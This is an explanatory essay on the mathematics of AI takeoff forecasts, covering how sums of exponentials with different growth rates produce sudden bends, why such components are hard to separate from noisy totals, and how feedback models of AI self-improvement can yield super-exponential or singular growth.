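# How exponential growth at differing rates can produce a sudden takeoff in AI self-improvement

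## Growth rates, self-improving AI and the claim to be tested

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is a period in which progress moves from its historical pace to a much faster one. One explanation of how smooth growth could produce a sudden takeoff involves adding two quantities, a large one that grows slowly and a small one that grows fast. Their total follows the slow quantity for a long time, then follows the fast one after it catches up. Some forecasters think AI research has this structure, with people's work growing slowly and AI systems' work growing fast. If they are right, forecasts that extend the old trend will be too low.

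### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity, *g*, is its proportional change per unit of time. A town that grows from 1,000 to 1,100 inhabitants in a year and a city that grows from a million to 1.1 million have the same growth rate, 10% a year, though the city has added a thousand times as many people. Growth is exponential when *g* stays constant. The quantity then doubles at fixed intervals, and the length of each interval, called the doubling time, is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by *g*. At 7% a year the doubling time is about ten years; at 69% a year, compounded continuously, it is one year.

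On a linear scale, every exponential curve seems to lie flat and then shoot up, and the point where it appears to turn depends only on the choice of axes. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion because equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year is therefore a straight line on this scale. In symbols, if A(t) = A₀e^(gt), then ln A(t) = ln A₀ + gt, a line whose slope is the growth rate g. A curve that looks steep on a linear scale isn't evidence of a takeoff, because growth at a constant rate also looks steep there. A takeoff has to appear as an upward bend in the logarithmic line.

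Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Singular growth is an extreme form of this, in which the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held throughout. Toby Ord (2026) carefully distinguishes the two in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. As an example of super-exponential growth that is not singular, he gives a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on. For singular growth, he borrows a thought experiment from Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, in which AI researchers running on computer chips double the speed of those chips in two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year.

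| Kind of growth | Months taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … |
| Super-exponential, not singular (Ord's example, from the smooth curve he gives for it) | 3.7, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 … |
| Singular (Solomonoff's example) | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … |

In Ord's example, the doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time still grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. In Solomonoff's, the doubling times add up to 48 months, so the curve reaches infinity at that point. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. People who use equations like Solomonoff's expect them to fail before that date, and claim only that they fit better than an exponential until they do.

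### Self-improvement and takeoff

The idea that AI might speed up its own development goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought people would then need to invent nothing further, so long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

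Good responded to an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good granted that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. That is a guess, and much depends on it. Good gives a reason to expect a loop in which better machines design better machines, but no reason to expect the loop to be fast. If each machine is harder to improve than the last, improvement may be slow or stop.

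Good's argument also starts from a machine that beats people at everything, whereas forecasters are now asking about the years before that, when people and machines share the work. He expected close partnerships of people and machines to perform the best intellectual feats until the ultraintelligent machine arrived.

The loop is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but the term's meaning varies. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reserves it for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Ord applies it to any process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, even if people still do almost all of the work and the gains only speed up progress by some multiple or soon fade. Ord's broader definition suits the question here better because it includes cases where AI's share of the work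 is still small but growing fast, which the newspaper's definition excludes.

"Takeoff" is also used loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on the work of the researcher Tom Davidson, says that with no takeoff, past progress in AI does nothing to speed up later progress. In a slow takeoff, early systems help a little and later ones much more, so the last stages take far less time than one would naively expect. In a fast takeoff, the change is sudden. "Slow" is relative, however. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, Paul Christiano predicts a slow takeoff that results in hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time. A takeoff also doesn't have to involve RSI. The same site reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for a sudden takeoff driven by self-improvement, now thinks that ordinary improvement by human researchers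 may produce large enough leaps first.

### What the measures of capability measure

Looking for a change in the rate of AI progress requires a measure of capability that works over many years, and such measures are hard to find. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, tends to be too hard for early systems and too easy for later ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

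METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gets round this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined sets of tasks that range from one-second snippets of software work to research problems on which experts can spend eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, has a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%.

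The time horizon counts the hours a person would need for a task, and a model may finish the same task far sooner. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures in engineering. He points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system did tasks of the kind tested with perfect reliability, at any length. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or at anything else the tasks do not test.

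The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method, which estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. A chain of such overlaps makes it possible to compare models over a longer period than any single benchmark could cover. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, so it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Differences between scores are meaningful, however, because a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper rise in scores over time indicates faster progress.

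When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line in the ECI can therefore represent the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon, and it would be a mistake to infer from the straight line that AI is improving "only" linearly. Ord finds the same confusion in discussions of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Acceleration in AI progress would appear on the ECI as a line that gets steeper.

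Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model) describes fitting the AECI to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic splits the record of its best models' AECI scores at some point and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and too few benchmarks are hard enough to estimate the newest models' scores precisely.

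The acceleration of progress, measured by a ratio of slopes, is how many times faster capability advances than it did in a stated earlier period. Labour uplift is how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it. Anthropic does not equate the two. It expects that, other things being equal, doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or output per hour.

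### The claim

The claim has two parts. The first is that a fast-growing process hidden under a slow-growing one produces an abrupt acceleration in AI. The second is that forecasts fitted to the earlier period of slow growth are therefore too low for AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that people do 1,000 units of AI research a year and that this figure doubles every ten years, while AI systems do one unit a year and double it every year. After four years, AI systems still do only about 1% of the work, so a plot of the total looks like the human trend. After eleven years the two amounts are nearly equal (the crossover), and three years later AI systems do about six times as much as people. The acceleration is abrupt only in comparison with the slower growth of the previous decade, since both growth rates stay constant and neither amount jumps from one day to the next.

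A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first four years would miss all of this. But acceleration alone does not make the forecast fail. The forecaster must also have overlooked the small, fast-growing part, and that part must have kept up its pace. Someone who counted AI work separately in the fourth year could have calculated the date of the crossover. If AI work had levelled off in the eighth year, the line drawn from the human trend would have been fairly accurate. The forecast also depends on which years the line is fitted to, since a line fitted to years in which the fast part dominates already reflects the fast rate.

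Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends that forecasters understand the process that generates a trend. For example, one can forecast an epidemic from how quickly the disease spreads and how many people are susceptible. This is sound advice, but forecasts made this way can still be wrong. I. J. Good reasoned from the process rather than a trend, and concluded, in a passage from his paper quoted on organism.earth, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

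Advocates and critics of the claim often confuse two mechanisms, composition and feedback. In the illustration, people and AI systems work side by side and have no effect on each other's growth. The growth rate of the total rises only because the faster-growing part makes up more of it. This composition effect cannot raise the total's growth rate above that of the faster part, and once that part dominates, growth is plain exponential again. With feedback, better AI systems do better research on AI, which raises the growth rate of the fast part itself, so that work that used to double in a year comes to double in eight months and then in six. How far this can go depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and on what Ord calls the generation time, which is the time from an improved AI to the next improvement it helps to make.

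Both mechanisms can operate at once, and nobody can tell them apart from a chart of the total alone. Ord thinks it plausible that AI capability will grow exponentially at human speed, then super-exponentially while AI shortens the loop, then exponentially again at a much faster machine speed, before levelling off. Adding two exponentials with different growth rates produces much the same bend without any feedback. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives a growth rate that increases over time as the mathematical mark of a fast takeoff, but either mechanism can produce one. A better test is the doubling time of the fast part by itself, which stays constant if only the mix is changing and shrinks if feedback is at work. Forecasters can measure both growth rates long before the crossover under a composition effect, but under feedback they can't yet measure the rate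 that will matter most, because it doesn't exist yet.

Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that most people debate whether AI has hit a plateau, while Silicon Valley debates whether its progress is exponential or super-exponential. The evidence comes from historical data on world output and epidemics, trends in AI capability and in the inputs to AI research, experiments on the speed of research, the record of earlier forecasts, and observations inside AI companies, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

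## What happens when exponentials with different growth rates are combined

### The growth rate of a sum

The composition effect follows from a few lines of algebra. Let the slow part be S(t) = S₀e^(g_s t) and the fast part F(t) = F₀e^(g_f t), where g_f is larger than g_s, and let the total be T = S + F. Per unit of time, the slow part adds g_s S to the total and the fast part adds g_f F. Dividing the sum of these by T gives the total's growth rate:

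g_T = (1 − w) g_s + w g_f, where w = F/T is the fast part's share of the total.

When two exponentially growing quantities are added, the total's growth rate is the average of their growth rates, weighted by each one's share of the total. If 99% of the total grows at 10% a year and the other 1% grows at 100% a year, the total grows at 10.9%, only 0.9 percentage points faster than if all of it grew at 10%.

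The average applies to growth rates, not to doubling times. Suppose one part doubles every twelve months and another, currently the same size, doubles every three. They grow at one and four doublings a year, so their total is growing at 2.5 doublings a year. That is a doubling time of 4.8 months, whereas averaging twelve and three would give 7.5.

Both rates are constant, so g_T can change only through w. The ratio of the fast part to the slow one, F/S, is itself an exponential, and it grows at the rate g_f − g_s. Rewriting the share in terms of that ratio gives

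w(t) = 1 / (1 + (S₀/F₀) e^(−(g_f − g_s)t)),

which is the logistic or S-shaped curve. The share creeps up from near zero, climbs quickly through the middle and flattens out near 100%. The crossover, where F equals S, comes at

t* = ln(S₀/F₀) / (g_f − g_s).

When the fast part makes up 10% of the total, it is one ninth the size of the slow part, and at 90% it is nine times the size. To go from 10% to 90%, F/S has to grow by a factor of 81, which takes a time of ln 81 / (g_f − g_s), or about 4.39 / (g_f − g_s).

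The starting sizes do not appear in that last expression, so a smaller fast part delays the bend without making it more gradual. Only the gap between the growth rates determines how abrupt the bend is. If the fast part's growth rate is ten times the slow part's, the fast part's share rises from 10% to 90% in about 0.7 of the slow part's doubling time. At one and a half times the slow part's rate, the same rise takes nearly thirteen of those doubling times, which few people would call a takeoff.

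The algebra also applies to decaying quantities, which have negative growth rates, so we can check it against radioactive decay. A worked example on the mathematics site Symbolab fits measured activity with two components. One starts at about 1,109 and falls by 47.4% an hour, and the other starts at about 227 and falls by 5.1% an hour. The slower-decaying component counts as the fast part because its growth rate is higher (less negative). With hourly compounding, the formula gives a crossover at 2.7 hours, and the example's plotted curves cross after about three.

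### A worked example

Suppose a total starts at 1,000 units, with 999 in a slow part that doubles every year and one in a fast part that doubles every three months.

| Year | Slow part | Fast part | Total | Fast share | Doubling time of the total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1,998 | 16 | 2,014 | 0.8% | 11.7 |
| 2 | 3,996 | 256 | 4,252 | 6.0% | 10.2 |
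| 3 | 7,992 | 4,096 | 12,088 | 33.9% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15,984 | 65,536 | 81,520 | 80.4% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 31,968 | 1,048,576 | 1,080,544 | 97.0% | 3.1 |

The growth rates differ by 3 ln 2, or 2.08 a year, so the fast-growing part catches up with the slow-growing part after ln 999 / 2.08, or 3.3 years. Both parts are then close to 10,000. The fast-growing part rises from 10% of the total at about year 2.3 to 90% at about year 4.4.

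A forecaster who knows only the total would see it grow 4.25-fold by the end of year 2. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the readings for years 0 and 2 reaches 4.252^(5/2), or about 37 times the starting value, at year 5. (A least-squares line through all three yearly readings also gives 37.) The true figure is about 1,080 times the starting value, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 29. The forecaster had little evidence of the coming acceleration, because at year 2 the total was only 6% above what yearly doubling would have produced.

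The same mistake looks much smaller when measured in time. The total passes 37 times its starting value a little over three and a half years in, about 16 months before the forecast date. Someone who scores forecasts by the date of a given milestone may therefore find this one respectable, even though it is badly wrong about the level reached.

The error is always in the same direction. Differentiating the total's growth rate gives

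dg_T/dt = w(1 − w)(g_f − g_s)²,

which is positive whenever both parts are present. The logarithm of the total is therefore convex: it bends upward everywhere, and a straight line through any two of its points runs below the curve from then on. A later window makes the error smaller but cannot reverse it. The line through years 2 and 4 predicts about 357 times the starting value at year 5, which is a third of the truth.

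Someone who does know about the fast part can calculate the crossover, but the result is much more sensitive to the fast part's doubling time than to its starting size. If the fast part had started ten times smaller, the crossover would come 13 months later. If it doubled every four months instead of every three, the crossover would come 20 months later, at year 5. This is because the time to crossover depends only on the logarithm of the starting size, but is inversely proportional to the gap between the growth rates.

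### When the parts do not simply add

Adding the parts assumes that a unit of one can stand in for a unit of the other. Often it can't. A bakery with ten times the flour and the same oven doesn't bake ten times the bread. Economists usually handle the range of possibilities with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [a S^ρ + (1 − a) F^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, a is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho), which is at most 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which gives the formula its name, is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum and the inputs are perfect substitutes; when ρ is between 0 and 1, they are imperfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a product, S^a F^(1−a), and below 0 the inputs are complements. As ρ goes to minus infinity, output depends only on the scarcer input, just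 as the number of pairs of shoes depends on the scarcer of left and right shoes.

The growth rate of Y is once more a weighted average of g_s and g_f. The weight on the fast part is now

θ = (1 − a)F^ρ / [a S^ρ + (1 − a)F^ρ],

which is the percentage gain in output from one per cent more of the fast input. Differentiating gives

dg_Y/dt = ρ θ(1 − θ)(g_f − g_s)².

Everything on the right except ρ is positive, so the sign of ρ determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. The next table shows the worked example for four values of ρ, with equal weights and output starting at 1. Each forecast extends the line through years 0 and 2.

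| How the parts combine | Output at year 2 | Forecast for year 5 | Actual output at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 4.25 | 37 | 1,080 |
| Imperfect substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 5.9 | 85 | 1,360 |
| Product (ρ = 0) | 32 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 241 | 900,000 | 31,000 |

For substitutes, the logarithm of output is convex and the forecast is too low, as with the plain sum. When substitution is imperfect, the curve bends more gradually. With ρ = 0.5, the weight θ takes twice as long to go from 10% to 90% as it does with ρ = 1, and the forecast is too low by a factor of 16 instead of 29.

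When two exponentials are multiplied, their product grows at a constant rate. If Y is simply S times F, that rate is the sum of the inputs' growth rates, g_s + g_f. In the CES version, where the inputs have exponents a and 1 − a, it is a fixed weighted average of the two. Either way, extrapolating the past trend predicts future output exactly, however different the inputs' growth rates are. A small input growing very fast never makes the product accelerate, though one might expect it to, because its effect is fully included in the trend from the start.

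With complements, the output curve bends downward on a logarithmic scale. The fast input starts out scarce, so at first it is the bottleneck and output grows at nearly the fast rate. After the crossover, the slow input is the bottleneck and output growth settles to the slow rate. Extrapolating from the early years predicts an output of 900,000, but output reaches only 31,000, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 29. This overshoot exactly matches the undershoot for perfect substitutes. With ρ = −1 and equal weights, output is proportional to SF/(S + F). On a logarithmic scale, SF is a straight line and S + F is the sum that bends upward in the first example, so dividing by it bends output downward by the same amount. If the slow input is already the bottleneck at the start, output follows it throughout.

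To predict a takeoff, a forecaster needs to know how the inputs combine, as well as their two growth rates and a starting share. How human and AI research effort combine is disputed. The formula is also a simplification, because it holds ρ fixed while the inputs change by factors of thousands.

### One bend, then a steady rate

Even when the parts are perfect substitutes, the total never grows faster than its faster-growing part. In the worked example, the doubling time falls towards three months and stays there. On a log scale, the curve bends once, over about two years, and after that a straight line forecasts it well. A line through years 5 and 6 is only about 2% too low at year 7.

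While the bend lasts, however, the total can easily be mistaken for super-exponential growth. Its successive doublings take 11.9, 11.2, 8.9, 6.2, 4.6, 3.9, 3.5, 3.3 and 3.2 months. An observer who had seen only the first five would have good reason to make this mistake, and might extend the shrinking intervals to a date when they reach zero. That forecast would be far too high. The observer could see the error once the intervals levelled off at three months, but by then the acceleration would be mostly over.

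If a sum has more than two exponential parts, and each starts smaller and grows faster than the one before, the total can accelerate several times. The economist Robin Hanson modelled the long history of world output in roughly this way. Each acceleration needs its own part with its own growth rate, and the formula doesn't explain why another part would appear.

Combining exponentials also gives no reason to expect the fast part to keep growing, and most things that double quickly while they are small later stop. To reach the crossover in the example, the fast part has to grow about 10,000-fold, or a little over thirteen doublings, while the slow part grows only tenfold. By the end of year 2, the fast part has completed eight of those doublings. If it stopped growing then, the total at year 5 would be 32 times its starting value, and the naive forecast of 37 would be slightly too high.

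### Why the fast part is hard to find in the total

Fitting two exponentials to the total instead of one can avoid the error, but only with very precise data. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Modes*, a chapter from an engineering course, does this for the Fibonacci numbers by finding the dominant exponential, subtracting it, and identifying the second exponential in the small remainder. The calculation relies on numbers that are correct to about fifteen digits. In the worked example, the fast part at year 1 is 16 units out of 2,014, so a 1% error in measuring the total, about 20 units, is larger than the fast part itself.

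Gaspard de Prony invented a second method in 1795. *Exponential Data Fitting* (Pereyra and Scherer, 2009) explains that it recovers any number of exponentials from twice as many evenly spaced readings, so two exponentials need only four. The method works because such readings obey a simple recurrence. In the example, each year's total is 18 times the previous year's minus 32 times the total of the year before that: 18 × 2,014 − 32 × 1,000 = 4,252. The numbers 18 and 32 are the sum and product of the two parts' yearly growth factors, 2 and 16. Anyone who can work out 18 and 32 from the readings can therefore find both growth factors by solving a quadratic equation.

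Suppose our forecaster has readings at 0, 8, 16 and 24 months. If all four are exact, the method correctly returns a fast part that doubles every 3 months. If the second reading is 0.1% too high, the estimated doubling time falls to 2.6 months, and if it is 0.1% too low, the estimate rises to 3.4 months. If the reading is 1% too low, the estimate is 9.5 months, which would put any takeoff far in the future. If it is 1% too high, the method returns a component that multiplies by −6.5 every eight months, which is not exponential growth. Four readings are the minimum the method needs, and a longer series would average out some of the noise, but hardly any social or technological trend is measured to within 1%.

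Mathematicians call a problem like this ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data produce large errors in the answer. Varah (1982), in *On Fitting Exponentials by Nonlinear Least Squares*, credits Cornelius Lanczos with first pointing this out for exponentials, in 1956. Lanczos's classic example is a sum of three decays:

0.0951e^(−t) + 0.8607e^(−3t) + 1.5576e^(−5t)

Varah generated 33 readings from this sum, between t = 0 and t = 3.2, and fitted them with only two exponentials. The best fit was about 0.29e^(−1.52t) + 2.22e^(−4.47t). It has the wrong number of terms, and neither of its rates is correct. Yet over the whole range it stays within about 0.005 of the true curve, which starts at 2.51.

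Lanczos's example matters for forecasting because the two-term fit has no counterpart to the term that eventually dominates. That term, 0.0951e^(−t), decays most slowly but makes up less than 4% of the total at the start. By t = 5 the true sum is more than four times the fitted one, and the ratio keeps growing. The same problem arises with a sum of growing exponentials, because dividing it by a known exponential that grows fast enough turns it into a sum of decaying ones, in which the fastest-growing term becomes the slowest to decay.

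The comparison makes the two-term curve look somewhat better than it is. Varah's fit minimises absolute errors, so the tiny values near the end of the range have almost no effect on it. On a logarithmic scale the fit is visibly off by t = 3, where it is more than a third too low. A forecaster working with logarithms would notice a discrepancy sooner than one using Varah's procedure, if the small values were measured accurately enough to trust.

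Separating a sum of exponentials into its terms is difficult even when the number of terms is known. NIST, the US standards agency, tests fitting software with readings from Lanczos's sum, rounded to different numbers of digits. The best three-term fit to the six-digit data in NIST's *Lanczos2* gives a first amplitude of about 0.096, close to the true 0.0951, while the best fit to the five-digit data in *Lanczos3* gives about 0.087. Dropping the sixth digit, which is far beyond the precision of most real measurements, raises the error from roughly 1% to 9%.

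Varah also calculated how much the two fitted rates could change if each reading were wrong by up to 0.001. For Lanczos's data, the slower decay rate could be anything from at least 1.27 to 1.8. The uncertainty was much greater for another sum with the same three rates but different amplitudes, whose faster fitted rate could be as low as 5.7 or as high as 20. Varah considered numerical results with two exponentials "dubious enough" and those with three or more almost certainly meaningless.

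*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) explains that the parts of a sum can compensate for one another, so the total hardly changes when one rate is lowered and another raised. The data therefore determine a few combinations of the rates but leave each individual rate almost unconstrained. The paper notes that such a model can still predict values between observed points well, because those values depend on the same combinations. A takeoff forecast, however, depends on the growth rate of the fast part alone, which early totals leave undetermined.

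Exponentials are easier to separate when their rates differ widely and the data contain little noise. Andrei Istratov and Oleg Vyvenko's review *Exponential analysis in physical phenomena* (1999) shows that two decays can be told apart only if the ratio of their time constants exceeds a limit calculated from the signal-to-noise ratio. *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* (2025) proves that recovering the rates and amplitudes is a well-posed problem when the noise is small enough and has a particular structure. Errors in economic statistics or AI benchmarks are not guaranteed to meet either condition.

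This problem can be solved by getting information about the parts from a source other than the total. Kaufmann notes in *Fitting a Sum of Exponentials to Numerical Data* that if the growth rates are already known, finding the amounts is a linear problem and usually a well-behaved one. *Half-Life measurement*, a post to the physics mailing list Phys-L, gives an example with a mixture of two radioactive isotopes. It uses published values for the isotopes' lifetimes and fits only the amounts and the background count. The estimate for the scarcer isotope was 1,163 with a standard error of 9, although the other isotope was about sixty times as abundant.

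New technologies don't have published growth rates the way isotopes have published lifetimes, so a forecaster usually has to count the fast part directly. The count can be quite rough. Suppose that in the worked example someone counts the fast part separately at years 0 and 1, and that each count may be off by 10%. In the worst case, where the two errors are in opposite directions, the estimated doubling time is still between 2.8 and 3.2 months. This is more accurate than the estimate from the total when a single reading was off by 0.1%. With a good figure for the slow part, the forecaster could predict at year 1, when the fast part is still under 1% of the total, that the crossover will come between years 3.1 and 3.6 if both growth rates hold.

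## How feedback makes the growth rate itself rise

A forecaster who measures the fast-growing part separately can predict when the crossover will happen only if that part's growth rate stays constant. Feedback makes the rate rise, so a doubling time measured this year may be too long for next year. Most mathematical work on this feedback loop starts from one simple equation, and several papers from 2026 revise the conclusions drawn from it.

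### When the growth rate depends on the level

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, or for the efficiency of their software. The standard model makes the speed at which A improves depend on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant, and the exponent p measures how strongly the level feeds back into the speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = kA^(p−1). When p is 1, the growth rate is simply k, and growth is exponential. When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the solution is

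A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(p−1)), with t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g₀),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The bracket reaches zero at time t*, so A goes to infinity on a definite date. In this model any p above 1, however slightly above, gives singular growth.

Suppose p is 1.2 and A starts out growing at a rate of one doubling a year, so g₀ is 0.69. The limit t* is then 1/(0.2 × 0.69), or about 7.2 years. The first three doublings take 11.2, 9.8 and 8.5 months. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, because 2^(−0.2) is 0.87. The first ten doublings take almost five and a half years, and infinitely many more fit into the remaining 22 months. If p were 0.8 instead, A would be only 32 times its starting value after 7.2 years, compared with about 150 times at a constant growth rate.

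### Where the exponent comes from

Economists derive the exponent from a model of research that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. His equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication: people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much. The parameter β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers is fixed. To keep it constant, the number of researchers has to grow, and A then grows at λ/β times the researchers' growth rate. If λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5, for example, a workforce growing at 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year.

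AI changes this because better software can itself supply researchers. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is the compute they run on, C, multiplied by the efficiency of their software, A. Substituting L = CA gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With compute held fixed, this is the standard model with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, which is also when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent instead. The exponent and the ratio pass 1 together but otherwise differ. An exponent of 1.2 can come from λ = 0.75 and β = 0.55, where the ratio is about 1.4, or from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, where it is 3.

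When software efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.55, effective research rises by only 68%, because some of the work is duplicated. Each further percentage gain also becomes 46% harder. Research has increased more than difficulty, so the growth rate rises by 15% and the next doubling takes 13% less time, as in the worked case. If β were 0.85, each further gain would become 80% harder, and the growth rate would fall by about 7% with every doubling.

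If compute keeps growing at a constant rate, a feedback loop with r below 1 raises software's growth rate to a new constant level, which is r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute. At r = 0.5, software improves as fast as compute grows, and at r = 0.8 it improves four times as fast.

The equation also omits human researchers. If H is human research labour, and a unit of AI labour can replace a unit of it, then L = H + CA, which is again the sum of a slow-growing part and a fast-growing part. While H makes up most of the total, doubling A hardly changes L, so the feedback has almost no effect. If human labour and compute are both fixed, the growth rate of A starts to rise only when AI systems supply more than 1/r of all research labour. That threshold is about 70% at r = 1.4 and a third at r = 3. The growth rate can therefore go years without rising, even when the feedback is strong enough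 to produce runaway growth later.

Ord points out that an equation in which A means efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. He treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Loops that run through several sectors

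AI systems could improve other things besides software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. It finds two channels that reinforce each other, a technological one in which an advance in one sector helps researchers elsewhere, and an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two channels together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so no single sector has to pass the threshold alone.

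Suppose that AI labour depends on both software efficiency and chip efficiency, and that research on each gets a fixed share of that labour. Doubling cumulative research in both areas raises software efficiency by a factor of 2^0.7 and chip efficiency by a factor of 2^0.4. Either loop alone would slow down, because its returns (0.7 or 0.4) are below 1. But the two gains multiply, so the same number of chips provides 2^1.1 times as much AI labour, and progress accelerates.

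In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They also report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. Feedback through the economy may be important. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

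Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The essay is based on mathematical work by two of the paper's co-authors, but the odds are judgements, not measurements. The loops with the best odds are probably also the slowest, which makes it difficult to add the loops together. New software can be running within hours, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build.

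### Loops take time

All the equations so far assume that an improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, people or AI systems first have to design, train, test and deploy the next system. Ord compares the process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough that we hear a continuous howl, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

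Singular growth is impossible if every pass through the feedback loop takes the same time, because by any given date the loop has run a finite number of times and each run has added a finite amount. The next table compares two versions of the worked case (p = 1.2), one in which improvements feed back continuously and one in which they feed back only every six months. Both start at one doubling a year.

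| Year | Constant growth rate | Continuous feedback | Feedback every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 57 | 34 |
| 5 | 32 | 370 | 120 |
| 6 | 64 | 7,400 | 570 |
| 7 | 128 | 44 million | 3,900 |
| 8 | 256 | (limit reached at 7.2 years) | 45,000 |

The delay makes little difference in the first three years but an enormous difference after six. Growth with the delay is still super-exponential, since the gain per loop rises from 41% at the start to more than threefold in the eighth year. But a fixed delay rules out a singularity, so any date for one predicted from the continuous equation would be wrong.

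Singular growth becomes possible again if the loop itself gets shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive loops, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ be the gains they produce. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite;
- the sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + …, is infinite.

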